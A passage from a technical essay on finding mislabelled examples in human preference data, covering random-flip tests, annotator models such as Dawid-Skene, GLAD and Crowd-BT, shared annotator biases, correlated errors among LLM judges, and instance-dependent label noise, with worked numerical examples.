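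This signal exists only if the neighbours agree with each other. George and colleagues point out that an error is unmistakable only where there are many similar examples and nearly all have the same label. If the labels are evenly mixed, none of them stands out as wrong. If there are few similar examples, a correct but unusual one can look just like a mistake.

Even random flips can be hard to find. Müller and Markert (2019), in *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets*, flipped 3% of the labels in 29 datasets, then ranked the labels by the probability a trained classifier assigned to them, lowest first. This method is loss-based rather than data attribution, but it uses the same signal. Precision in the top 1% of the list was 0.99 for images of clothing and 0.18 for records of credit card defaults, probably because a picture shows the type of garment, while the 23 facts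 recorded about a customer leave much of the risk of default unexplained.

Preference data probably falls in between. The InstructGPT contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, so on many pairs a flipped label wouldn't contradict a clear majority. A high score on digits or clothing is weak evidence of how many random flips the same method would find among preference labels.

### Is it a necessary check?

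Random flips are among the easiest errors to find, so it is reasonable to require any general-purpose detector to pass this test. A method that misses a label contradicted by all its neighbours is unlikely to find an error that many other labels support.

The test also exposes faults in a method's design. Deng and colleagues found that gradient similarity did no better than random, even on a logistic regression, when they scaled every gradient to the same length. This scaling gives every label the same self-influence. Without it, the method did much better than random.

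However, a detector built to find one particular error can do badly on this test and still be useful. In the length example, if the validation set has one correct label, on a pair whose shorter response is better, every label on the other kind of pair scores zero. With 10% random flips, 80 of the 100 wrong labels score zero, and the AUROC is only 0.68. But the detector still ranks every wrong label on the pairs it was built for above all the other labels, which is what a team concerned about length bias needs.

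Passing the test doesn't show that a method measures influence accurately. DataInf sometimes had a higher AUROC than the exact formula it approximates. Kwon and colleagues suggest this is because correct but ambiguous labels can also have a large influence, so a more faithful estimate may produce more false alarms. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, computed exact effects for a small image classifier and found that the ranking changed substantially when they measured the effect on the model's raw score for a class instead of on its loss. Two methods may therefore perform differently on the flip test because they measure different effects, not because one is less accurate.

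The test also doesn't show that fixing the labels at the top of the list will improve the model. In *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, the methods that found the most planted errors often flagged labels that had little effect on performance. Another method found fewer planted errors, but correcting the labels it flagged raised accuracy significantly. In OpenDataVal, Data-OOB was the best at finding flips but often worse than random at identifying the most helpful examples.

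Most importantly for preference data, a method that finds random flips may not find systematic errors. For example, the precision of Müller and Markert's method on CIFAR-100 photos fell from 0.94 to 0.43 when they swapped labels only between related classes.

### Real errors in the "clean" data

The first step of the test assumes that the original labels are right, which is rarely true. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels are wrong in ten widely used benchmark datasets. When Müller and Markert ran their detector on the original versions of CIFAR-100, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they found errors that they believe nobody had published before. A flip test would have counted each of these errors as a false alarm.

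The problem is probably worse for preference labels. Suppose 13% of 1,000 preference labels are wrong, as in the random sample that Min and colleagues had checked, and a researcher flips 100 of them at random. About 13 of those flips will correct a wrong label, but the test will still count those labels as errors.

| Label | Count | Actually wrong | Wrong according to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
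| Right, left alone | 783 | No | No |
| Right, then flipped | 87 | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong, left alone | 117 | Yes | No |
| Wrong, then flipped | 13 | No | Yes |

A perfect detector would rank the 204 labels that are actually wrong above all the others. On this test, it would score an AUROC of 0.87, and its precision among the top 100 labels would average 43%.

Suppose that the 130 original errors come from a bias that most annotators share, and that the reward model has learned it. The 117 errors that remain agree with the model, so a detector that looks for disagreement misses them. The 13 corrected labels contradict the model, so the detector flags them along with the 87 new errors. Its AUROC on the test is 1.0, even though it misses more than half of the wrong labels and would send 13 correct ones to reviewers.

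## Errors that belong to particular annotators

Random flips don't depend on who made each label. In real data, one careless or biased annotator can leave hundreds of related errors. A team that records who labelled what can look for these errors by comparing people's answers, and statistical models can do this even when none of the right answers are known. Medicine faced this problem before machine learning did, because it often lacks an error-free test. Walter and Irwig cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard.

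### Estimating error rates without the answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, built their model for patient records, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true response may be unavailable. Each annotator gets a confusion matrix, which lists the probability of each answer they could give for each possible true answer. When annotators choose between two responses, left and right, the matrix has only two free numbers: how often the annotator picks left when left is better, and how often they pick right when right is better. The model assumes that these numbers are the same for every pair, and that annotators make their mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed.

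If we knew the true answers, we could calculate the matrices, and if we knew the matrices, we could work out the most probable answers. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between the two:

1. For each pair, take the share of annotators who chose left as the probability that left is better.
2. Treat those probabilities as the truth and calculate each annotator's matrix, along with the overall share of pairs in which left is better.
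3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability for each pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Here is one round for three annotators and six pairs:

| Pair | A | B | C | Probability left is better, from votes | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Left | Left | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 2 | Left | Left | Right | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 3 | Left | Left | Right | 0.67 | 0.83 |
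| 4 | Right | Right | Right | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 5 | Right | Right | Left | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 6 | Left | Right | Right | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The starting probabilities add up to 3, so left is better in half of the pairs. A chose left on pairs 1, 2, 3 and 6, whose probabilities add up to 2.67. The estimate is therefore that A picks left 2.67/3, or 8/9, of the time when left is better. The same calculation gives the other numbers:

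| Annotator | Picks left when left is better | Picks right when right is better |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8/9 | 5/9 |
| B | 7/9 | 7/9 |
| C | 4/9 | 7/9 |

Annotator A seems to favor the left response. On pair 6 the annotators chose left, right and right. If left is better, the chance of those three answers is 8/9 × 2/9 × 5/9 = 0.110. If right is better, it is 4/9 × 7/9 × 7/9 = 0.269. The new probability that left is better is 0.110/(0.110 + 0.269), or 0.29.

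Pairs 5 and 6 both had two votes for right, but the model now gives right a much higher probability on pair 5. A picks right five times as often when right is better as when left is better, so A's vote for right on pair 5 is strong evidence. C's vote for right on pair 6 is weaker evidence, because C picks right only 1.4 times as often when right is better. The model also estimates the probability that each label is wrong, which is 71% for A's label on pair 6. It can therefore detect wrong labels without gradients or a reward model, although six pairs are too few for reliable estimates.

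Dawid and Skene describe EM as "slow but sure". It never makes the fit worse, but it can converge to a local optimum, so *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) suggests running it from several starting points.

A confusion matrix for left and right can reveal an annotator who favours one side of the screen, but not one who favours long responses, because the longer responses appear on both sides.

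### Difficulty, content and points of view

Later models relax the assumption that an annotator is equally accurate on every item. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), introduced GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties), in which

P(label is correct) = σ(ability × easiness).

Easiness is always positive. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on a pair with an easiness of 1, and 62% on a harder pair with an easiness of 0.25. An annotator with an ability of zero is guessing, and one with a negative ability can tell the responses apart but tends to choose the wrong one.

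In a simulation where half of the images were hard, GLAD got 4.5% of the final labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's model and 11.2% for a majority vote. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, but this must be reversed, because a majority vote would almost never have been wrong if 48 of the 50 annotators had been right on 95% of the hard images. On real photos of smiles, which annotators classified as spontaneous or social, GLAD matched two experts' labels on 78% of images, compared with 72% for the majority vote.

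In GLAD, difficulty can lower a capable annotator's accuracy to one half, but no further. The model therefore cannot represent a pair that misleads most capable annotators, and tends to accept their answer as correct. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, add other item properties, such as how easy the correct label is to guess. They argue that Dawid and Skene's model misses patterns in real ratings and that this biases models trained on its output.

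Raykar and colleagues also used the content of the items. They trained a classifier to recognise cancer in medical images that several radiologists had labelled. In Dawid and Skene's model, every item starts with the same probability of being positive. Raykar and colleagues replaced this with the classifier's prediction for each image, then retrained the classifier on the updated probabilities in each round of EM. For preference labels, a reward model could replace the classifier.

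In one simulation with one expert and seven novices, the estimated labels had an AUROC of 0.967, compared with 0.872 for majority voting. One expert can therefore outweigh a majority of novices, as long as the novices make their errors independently. The advantage was much smaller with four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions (0.944 compared with 0.937). Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that neither of the model's main assumptions is entirely true, because some radiologists are better at spotting particular kinds of lesion and nearly all agree on an advanced cancer.

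*The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (Welinder, Branson and colleagues, 2010) models each annotator with a personal decision boundary. Every item has several hidden features, and each annotator sees them with some noise, weighs them differently and says yes if the weighted total passes a personal threshold. For preference labels, the features could be the differences in quality and length between the two responses. Suppose an annotator gives quality a weight of 0.5 and length a weight of 1, with a threshold of zero and standard normal noise in the total. If the better response is one unit higher in quality and one unit longer, the annotator picks it 93% of the time (the probability that a standard normal variable is below 1.5). If it is one unit shorter instead, the annotator picks it 31% of the time.

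The model can infer such differences from the labels alone. In one experiment, Welinder and colleagues told some annotators to classify computer-generated creatures by height and others to use colour. The model recovered both features and both groups of annotators from 20 labels on each of 200 images. It also identified a few annotators who had misread an ambiguous instruction and inverted their answers.

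A test with photos of waterbirds was harder. Forty annotators per image said whether they saw a duck, and many of them counted grebes, or grebes and geese, as ducks. The majority vote was right for 68.3% of the 240 images, GLAD for 60.4% and Welinder and colleagues' model for 75.4%. An annotator who took the most common confusion to its extreme and called every waterbird a duck would have been right for 58.3%, only 2.1 percentage points below GLAD.

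### A version for comparisons

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, adapted these ideas to the Bradley-Terry model. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives each item a score s and each annotator a number η, the probability of agreeing with the true order of a pair. The probability that the annotator prefers item i to item j is

η σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) + (1 − η) σ(sⱼ − sᵢ).

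If item i scores 2 points higher than another item, the original Bradley-Terry model gives it a 0.88 chance of being preferred. For an annotator with η = 0.9 the chance is 0.80, and with η = 0.5 it is 0.50 whatever the scores are, so that annotator's labels have no effect on the ranking. With η = 0.1 it is 0.20. A value below one half marks someone who consistently reverses the order, perhaps from misreading the instructions, and the model uses that person's labels as evidence for the opposite order. Chen and colleagues point out that an earlier model, which gives unreliable annotators a larger variance, cannot separate these annotators from people who answer at random.

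They simulated 100 annotators who compared 100 items, with ten labels on each of 400 pairs, and measured the share of item pairs that each method ordered correctly:

| Average η | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, assuming at first that everyone is reliable | Crowd-BT, starting from five pairs with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 0.500 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| 0.333 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |

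When most annotators reversed the correct order, Crowd-BT treated their labels as correct and ranked the items almost backwards. Testing each annotator at the start on five pairs whose correct order was known was enough to fix this.

In a real test, 624 people compared the reading difficulty of 491 documents. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for Bradley-Terry and 66.9% for Bradley-Terry after a majority vote. The gain is small, perhaps because the annotators were already good. Crowd-BT rated about half of them as perfect, although they averaged only about 20 labels each.

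A single number per annotator can't represent a bias such as preferring longer answers. An annotator with this bias might pick the better response 93% of the time when it is longer and 31% when it is shorter. If the better response is longer in four-fifths of pairs, as in the earlier length example, this annotator is right 81% of the time overall. Crowd-BT would tend to give this annotator about the same η as one who makes careless mistakes on 19% of all pairs. It would treat the biased annotator's labels as equally reliable on both kinds of pair, although most of them are wrong when the better response is shorter. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, a 2019 paper, addresses worker biases in comparisons, which earlier models had overlooked.

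### Why overlapping labels are necessary

The simplest version, with one accuracy per annotator, shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. A and C agree 66% of the time, and B and C 62%. For any two annotators with accuracies a and b,

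2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1),

so the three agreement rates give 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two values that involve A and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. A's accuracy is therefore 0.9, and we have found it without knowing a single correct answer.

An accuracy of 0.1 satisfies the same equation. If A, B and C were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, they would agree exactly as often as before. Choosing the true solution requires outside knowledge, usually the assumption that most annotators do better than guessing. Crowd-BT failed at an average η of 0.333 because this assumption was false.

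Two annotators are too few to estimate each one's accuracy from agreement, because they provide one agreement rate for two unknown accuracies. The full Dawid-Skene model also needs at least three. With three annotators and two possible answers, it has seven unknowns (two per annotator, plus the share of pairs in which the left response is better). The three annotators' answers can combine in eight ways, which gives seven independent frequencies, as many as there are unknowns.

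The overlap can come from different annotators judging the same item in different pairs, without repeated labels on any pair. Chen and colleagues simulated one label on each of 4,000 pairs, and the estimated η values had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones. The ranking scored 0.946, compared with 0.894 for ten labels on each of 400 pairs. This worked because each of the 100 items appeared in about 80 comparisons.

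Preference data may also lack this kind of overlap. If each response appears in only one pair and each pair has one label, Crowd-BT's scores can fit every label whatever η is, so the data can't reveal which annotators are careless. A reward model can connect different annotators' labels, as the classifier did for Raykar and colleagues, because it applies what it learns from one pair to similar pairs that other people labelled.

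Differences in taste are harder to identify than differences in accuracy. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that when annotators have different preferences, pairwise choices alone can't identify the mix of preferences, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Crowd-BT avoids the problem by assuming that the responses have a single true order.

### When most annotators share a bias

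All these calculations break down if annotators tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose A, B and C each mislabel 5% of the pairs in which the better response is longer. On the other fifth of pairs, A and B are drawn to the longer response and choose wrongly 80% of the time, while C still errs on 5%. A and B now agree on 86% of pairs, and each agrees with C on 77%. The agreement formula gives these results:

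| Annotator | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 92% |
| B | 80% | 92% |
| C | 95% | 82% |

The model rates the best annotator as the worst. When A and B choose one response and C chooses the other, the model gives a 97% probability that A and B are right, but C is right in 77% of these cases. A team that used these estimates to find wrong labels would mostly flag C's correct labels.

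This happens because the errors of A and B are not independent given the true label. Both depend on length, which the model doesn't include, so the resulting agreement raises their estimated accuracies. With three annotators, the model fits the agreement rates perfectly, so the fit can't reveal the problem. With four or more, there are more agreement rates than accuracies, and a poor fit can reveal that some annotators err together, but not which group is right.

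Recoding the labels as "longer response better" and "shorter response better", instead of left and right, would solve this example. The errors would again be independent given the truth, and Dawid and Skene's model could represent the bias in its confusion matrices. With enough data, it would choose C's label when A and B chose the longer response. However, someone has to suspect a length bias first, and there may be other biases.

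Collecting more labels doesn't help if the additional annotators share the same bias, because their agreement only strengthens the consensus. Chen and colleagues suggest that if no expert is available, a team could treat the correct label for a pair as known when more than ten annotators have judged it and at least 90% agree. But if nearly all annotators share a bias, some of those labels will be wrong.

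Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) compared crowd and expert labels for the parts of speech in tweets in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*. The crowd's majority label differed from the expert label in 20.46% of cases. Some of these may be chance errors, but Chong and colleagues regard the differences as systematic mistakes that come from the crowdsourcing process.

At least one major preference dataset relied on annotators' errors cancelling out, which is reasonable when the errors are independent but not when annotators share them. Coyne quotes Anthropic researchers who in 2022 chose not to filter workers by agreement, although they banned a few who did very poor work. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as cost-effective as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

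### Recent work on preference data

Researchers have begun to use annotator models when training language models. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's method to preference labels with three possible answers: one response, the other, or a tie. Each annotator's reliability is their probability of answering correctly, averaged over the three possible true answers. The method replaces the majority vote with the most probable answer under the model and drops pairs for which that answer is a tie.

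Huang and colleagues then weight each remaining pair by how strongly the reliable annotators agree on it. They use these weights in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. With equally reliable annotators and a scaling constant of 0.5, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.98 and a pair with a 3–2 vote gets 0.53. Under their formula the weight never falls below 0.5, so even an evenly split pair keeps half its influence.

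The paper reports better alignment than standard methods. This doesn't show that the method found the mislabelled pairs, because giving less weight to disputed pairs could help by itself. The paper also says that annotators who receive many ambiguous pairs won't be unfairly penalised, which seems too optimistic because a confusion matrix has no term for difficulty. If most annotators share a bias, a wrong label that they all support receives the highest possible weight.

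Research on language models as judges has paid more attention to shared errors. These models can produce preference labels in place of people and often have similar training data. The title of a 2026 study, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gives the size of the problem for one panel. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, an average correlation of 0.44 between nine judges' errors would reduce them to two effective votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also treats such judges' errors as dependent and examines how this affects the strength of a consensus.

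Two methods model the dependence between judges. *CARE* (2026) adds hidden factors that sway all the judges at once, such as verbosity or formality. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) uses a type of model from physics that can link judges' votes directly to each other. It notes that earlier models, which group workers by source or organisation, may suit human crowds but not language models, whose shared errors rarely fall into neat groups. Human annotators may be less alike than language models, so the size of the effect may be different for them.

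Another approach is to add golden questions, which are pairs with known answers, to the annotators' work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes two models of a preference annotator. In the first, the annotator is either fully committed or answers at random. In the second, a number between 0 and 1 sets how closely the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Neither model covers annotators who invert their labels or prefer long answers.

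Golden questions can still expose such a preference if the team chooses them to test for it. In the example with A, B and C, 20 golden questions drawn at random would include about four in which the better response is shorter. A would get about 16 of the 20 right, the same as someone who is careless on every kind of pair. Scoring the two kinds of question separately would reveal the difference, because A is right on 20% of those where the better response is shorter and 95% of the rest.

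## Errors that depend on the example

An annotator who likes long responses may be reliable on most pairs and make most of their mistakes on pairs whose better response is shorter. To describe such errors, researchers let the chance of a mistake vary with the content of the example. Their basic tool is the noise transition matrix, which gives the probability of each recorded label for each possible true label:

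T_ij(x) = P(recorded label is j, given that the true label is i and the example is x)

An annotator's confusion matrix is the special case that describes one person and ignores x.

*Part-dependent Label Noise* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of label noise. Under uniform noise, every photo in a set has the same chance of a wrong label. Under class-conditional noise, every truck might have a 20% chance and every frog a 5% chance. Under instance-dependent noise, the chance can differ between two trucks, perhaps because one is blurred.

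### Class-conditional noise in preference labels

For preference labels, the classes are left and right, so a class-conditional matrix, like an annotator's confusion matrix, can describe only a preference for one side of the screen. Here is a matrix with made-up numbers:

| True label | Annotator picks left | Annotator picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Left better | 95% | 5% |
| Right better | 15% | 85% |

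If the display order is random, the better response is equally likely to appear on either side, so every pair has a 10% chance of a wrong label (the average of 5% and 15%), whatever it contains. The reward model's input doesn't include the display order, so in training this noise is the same as uniform random flips. Developers who recorded the order could still notice that three-quarters of the errors favour the left.

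Display position can distort the reward model if the order isn't random. For example, if a team always puts a newer model's response on the right, annotators who favour the left will make that model look worse than it is. Any other pattern in the errors must come from the content of the pair or from the annotator.

### Models of content-dependent noise

With boundary noise, errors are most common where the classes are hardest to tell apart. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, describe a simple version in which a straight line separates two classes and the chance of a flipped label falls with distance from the line. They consider this reasonable for human annotators, who should make more mistakes on harder examples. *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise* (2021) introduces a more flexible family, polynomial-margin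 diminishing noise. This family allows any amount of noise in a wide band around the boundary, according to the survey by Li and Zhu (2024), *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*.

Models of part-dependent noise are based on the assumption that people judge an example by its parts. Xia and colleagues give each part its own transition matrix and average the matrices, using the weights that best reconstruct the example from its parts. Suppose annotators make mistakes 5% of the time when they compare prose and 35% of the time when they compare code. A pair that is 40% prose and 60% code then has a 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 35% = 23% chance of being mislabeled. Learning the matrices requires anchor points, which are examples whose true class is practically certain. For preference labels, golden questions could serve as anchor points.

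The same paper includes a noise generator for experiments that uses an example's content only to choose which wrong class to assign, as in TracIn's flip test. For preference labels, the result is therefore close to uniform random flips.

Under group-dependent noise, every example in a group has the same transition matrix. The groups could be topics or languages, or the age, gender or race of the people whom the data describes. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) gives an example of how training on noisy labels without accounting for the groups can make a classifier seem fair when it isn't.

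A weaker assumption, called bounded noise, is that flip rates stay below some limit. *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (2017) uses the limits to find "distilled" examples, whose labels match those of the best possible classifier. For example, suppose that no flip rate exceeds 30% in either direction. If response B is more likely to be better, fewer than 65% of labels can favour A (at most half of them correctly, plus 30% of the other half by mistake). So if more than 65% of labels favour A on some kind of pair, A must be more likely to be better, and a team can keep those labels. Shares closer to one half remain ambiguous, and the paper argues that people need to relabel a small fraction of the examples.

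Most of these models don't account for who made each label. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) points out that they assume a single process produced all the errors in a dataset. The survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes some newer models that give each annotator a matrix that also varies with the example. These can represent an annotator who is careless only about code, but they have many more parameters to estimate.

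### Simulated annotators

For preference labels, the natural form of boundary noise has a flip rate that falls as the quality gap grows:

P(wrong label) = 1 / (1 + e^(β × gap))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with an extra constant, β, that sets how sensitive annotators are to differences. With β = 1, the flip rate is 38% for a gap of 0.5, 27% for a gap of 1 and 2% for a gap of 4.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built this formula into a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences. Simulated annotators compare short clips of simulated robots. The true reward is known, so every error is known too. There are six kinds of annotator:

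| Annotator | Behaviour | Pairs with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher total reward | None |
| Stoc | Follows the formula with β = 1 | Mostly close calls |
| Mistake | Copies Oracle, then flips 10% of labels | All pairs equally |
| Equal | Copies Oracle, but declares a tie when the gap is small | None, apart from the ties |
| Skip | Copies Oracle, but skips pairs in which both clips are poor | None |
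| Myopic | Gives less weight to earlier moments in the clip | Pairs whose better clip earns its reward early |

Two leading algorithms learned fairly well from Oracle, Equal and Skip, but often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake. Lee and colleagues tested one fault at a time and acknowledge that real human behaviour may not match any single fault.

Myopic is the closest of the six to a systematic human bias. It multiplies the weight of a reward by 0.9 for each step before the end of the clip. A clip that earns 10 points 20 steps before the end gets credit for only 1.2 points, so it loses to a clip that earns 5 points in the last step. Myopic makes this mistake every time it labels the pair, even though the first clip earns twice as many points.

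A Bradley-Terry reward model fits Mistake less well than Stoc, although Mistake looks simpler. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and 10% of the labels on each of the three pairs are wrong. To predict 90% for A over B and for B over C, the model needs a margin of 2.20 on both pairs. Margins add up, so the margin for A over C must be 4.39, which gives a prediction of 99%. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the best fit predicts 84% for the two neighbouring pairs and 96% for A over C. Uniform flips therefore distort the margins when quality gaps vary, although the order of the responses stays correct.

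### Close calls and misleading pairs

Two datasets can have the same error rate and need different remedies. In the first dataset below, errors are concentrated on close calls. In the second, they are concentrated on a few pairs where most annotators choose the worse response, even though the other is clearly better. Each dataset has 1,000 pairs, and 10% of individual labels are wrong. The last column assumes that five people label each pair and make mistakes independently.

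| Dataset | Kind of pair | Count | Single label wrong | Majority of five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close calls | Close | 400 | 22% | 7% |
| Close calls | Clear | 600 | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| Misleading pairs | Misleading | 100 | 82% | 96% |
| Misleading pairs | Other | 900 | 2% | Under 0.1% |

Majority voting reduces the overall error rate from 10% to 3.0% in the first dataset, but only to 9.6% in the second. It makes the labels on the misleading pairs less accurate. An error on a misleading pair also does more harm than an error on a close call, where the two responses are similar in quality.

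The two cases differ in whether the flip rate exceeds one half. Under Bradley-Terry noise it never does, so an experiment that introduces errors this way includes no misleading pairs.

### What a model can learn from noisy labels

Menon and colleagues asked when a model trained on unlimited noisy labels would still learn the right answers. Let p be the true probability that response A is better, and let f be the flip rate for that pair. The share of labels that favour A is then

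1/2 + (1 − 2f)(p − 1/2).

If f is below one half, this share is above one half exactly when p is. The best classifier for the noisy labels is therefore also the best one for the true labels, even if f varies from pair to pair. The researchers also show that if no flip rate exceeds 40%, an imperfectly trained classifier's avoidable error on the true labels is at most five times its avoidable error on the noisy ones. This factor is 1/(1 − 2f), with f set to the highest flip rate, so it grows quickly as that rate approaches one half.

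This result assumes that a pair has the same flip rate whichever response is better. Length bias violates this assumption. Suppose the shorter response is better with probability 0.6. Annotators wrongly choose the longer response 30% of the time when the shorter one is better, and wrongly choose the shorter response 5% of the time when the longer one is better. The share of labels for the shorter response is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.44, so most labels wrongly favor the longer response, even though both flip rates are well below one half.

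The guarantee also covers only which response wins, not how clearly it wins. Suppose A is better with probability 0.9 in one pair and 0.7 in another, and the flip rates are 30% and 5%. The shares of labels for A are then 0.66 and 0.68, so A's advantage looks slightly larger in the second pair, where it is actually smaller. The sizes of a reward model's margins may therefore be misleading even when their signs are right.

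Menon and colleagues proved that this ordering holds under boundary noise, where flip rates are highest when p is near one half and fall as p moves toward zero or one. If the rates differ between the two directions, the difference must also follow a regular pattern. They tested this kind of noise on handwritten sixes and sevens, after removing the digits closest to the boundary. With 30% of the training labels flipped, a simple linear model classified 94% of test digits correctly. With 45% flipped, its accuracy fell to 69%, while a method designed for this noise reached 81%.

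### What labels alone cannot reveal

Finding wrong labels is harder than training a good classifier, because it requires separating annotators' errors from real uncertainty about the answer. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022) give an example in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*. Suppose 70% of the labels on some kind of pair favour A. Perhaps A is always better and annotators make mistakes 30% of the time. Or perhaps A is better in 70% of these pairs, and annotators make mistakes on 10% of those and 23% of the rest. The share of wrong labels is 30% in the first case and 14% in the second, but the labels look the same. With one label per pair, collecting more pairs doesn't help distinguish the two cases.

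*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) constructs a similar example with three classes and notes that existing methods avoid the problem by making extra assumptions. One common assumption is that labels with a small loss are correct. Any detector that ranks labels by loss also relies on this assumption.

Collecting several labels per pair can solve part of the problem. Liu and colleagues proved that three independent labels with the same flip rates are necessary and sufficient to identify those rates. With two possible answers, this follows from the same kind of counting as for Dawid and Skene's model. There are three unknowns (the chance that A is better and the flip rate in each direction), and the frequencies of zero, one, two and three votes for A provide three independent numbers. Two labels per pair would provide only two. The calculation needs many similar pairs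 with the same flip rates, because the votes on a single pair give only one observation.

Labels on similar examples can sometimes replace repeated labels on one example. If an example and its two nearest neighbours have the same true label and the same flip rates, their three labels work like three labels on one example. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 99% of images had the same true label as their two nearest neighbours when the features used to find neighbours came from a network trained on clean labels. With features learned from noisy labels, the share was mostly around 80% or higher. For preference labels, someone would first have to decide what makes two pairs similar, since two pairs about the same topic might differ in the feature that misleads annotators.

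As with accuracies estimated from agreement, a team can't tell even from three labels whether most annotators are right or wrong. On the misleading pairs in the table above, where 82% of labels are wrong, the votes look exactly like those on pairs where 18% are wrong and the other response is better. The team again has to assume that most annotators are right, or check some of the answers.

*Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers* (Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu, 2024) studies a case in which most examples share a transition matrix and a minority are outliers with their own flip rates. It shows that labels from one annotator can't reveal the outliers, even if we know they are rare. A flexible classifier can learn the mistaken labels as if they were correct.

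Using more annotators can make the outliers detectable. Suppose annotator A picks the left response 90% of the time when it is better and 10% when it isn't, while annotator B does so 70% and 30% of the time. On ordinary pairs, B's chance of picking left is 25% plus half of A's chance. A pair on which A picks left 90% of the time and B only 30% breaks this rule, so it must be an outlier. According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, two annotators can be enough under this model. That is fewer than Liu and colleagues require, because each annotator has the same error rates on all ordinary examples.

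However, an outlier that misleads both annotators in proportion to their usual accuracy still follows the rule. If the left-hand response is better but A picks the right-hand one 90% of the time and B picks it 70% of the time, the pair looks like an ordinary one whose right-hand response is better. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues assumes such cases don't occur.

The researchers tested their method on real labels, which they collected from 100 people for 2,514 images. The labels had an average error rate of 42.68%. A classifier trained with the method reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 81.1% for the next-best method. The images that the method scored as the strongest outliers were visibly more confusing. The researchers acknowledge that outliers might not be rare in practice, since every label could depend on its example to some degree.

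### How people mislabel photos

The best evidence on patterns in human labeling errors comes from image labels, because the true classes are usually clear. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had people relabel the 50,000 training photos in each of two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, to create CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N.

For CIFAR-10N, 747 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk sorted tiny photos into ten classes, and three different workers labelled each photo. The researchers rejected only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, and did not use the original labels to screen anyone. For CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each photo by picking a broad category and then one of 100 classes. The error rates are measured against the original labels:

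| Set of labels | Wrong |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, each of the three single labels | 17.2%, 18.1%, 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority of three | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, a wrong label wherever any of the three is wrong | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100N, broad category | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-100N, exact class | 40.2% |

Errors seem to cluster on certain photos. If errors in the three labels were independent, about 44% of photos would have at least one wrong label, but only 40.2% do. Some of this clustering may arise because whole classes are hard to label, such as animals that resemble each other.

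Wei and colleagues therefore looked within classes. They used a neural network's features to divide the photos of each class into five clusters of similar images, and measured how often workers gave each label in each cluster. They then generated artificial errors with the same class-level transition matrix as the human ones. The two sets of errors should have looked alike in every cluster if human errors depended only on the class, but they differed (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶), and the difference was statistically significant for every class except automobiles. The test reuses the same labels ten times with slightly altered images, so this p-value probably overstates the evidence. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that an earlier test reached the same conclusion for Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photos, but those labels come from the text around images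 on shopping websites, not from annotators.

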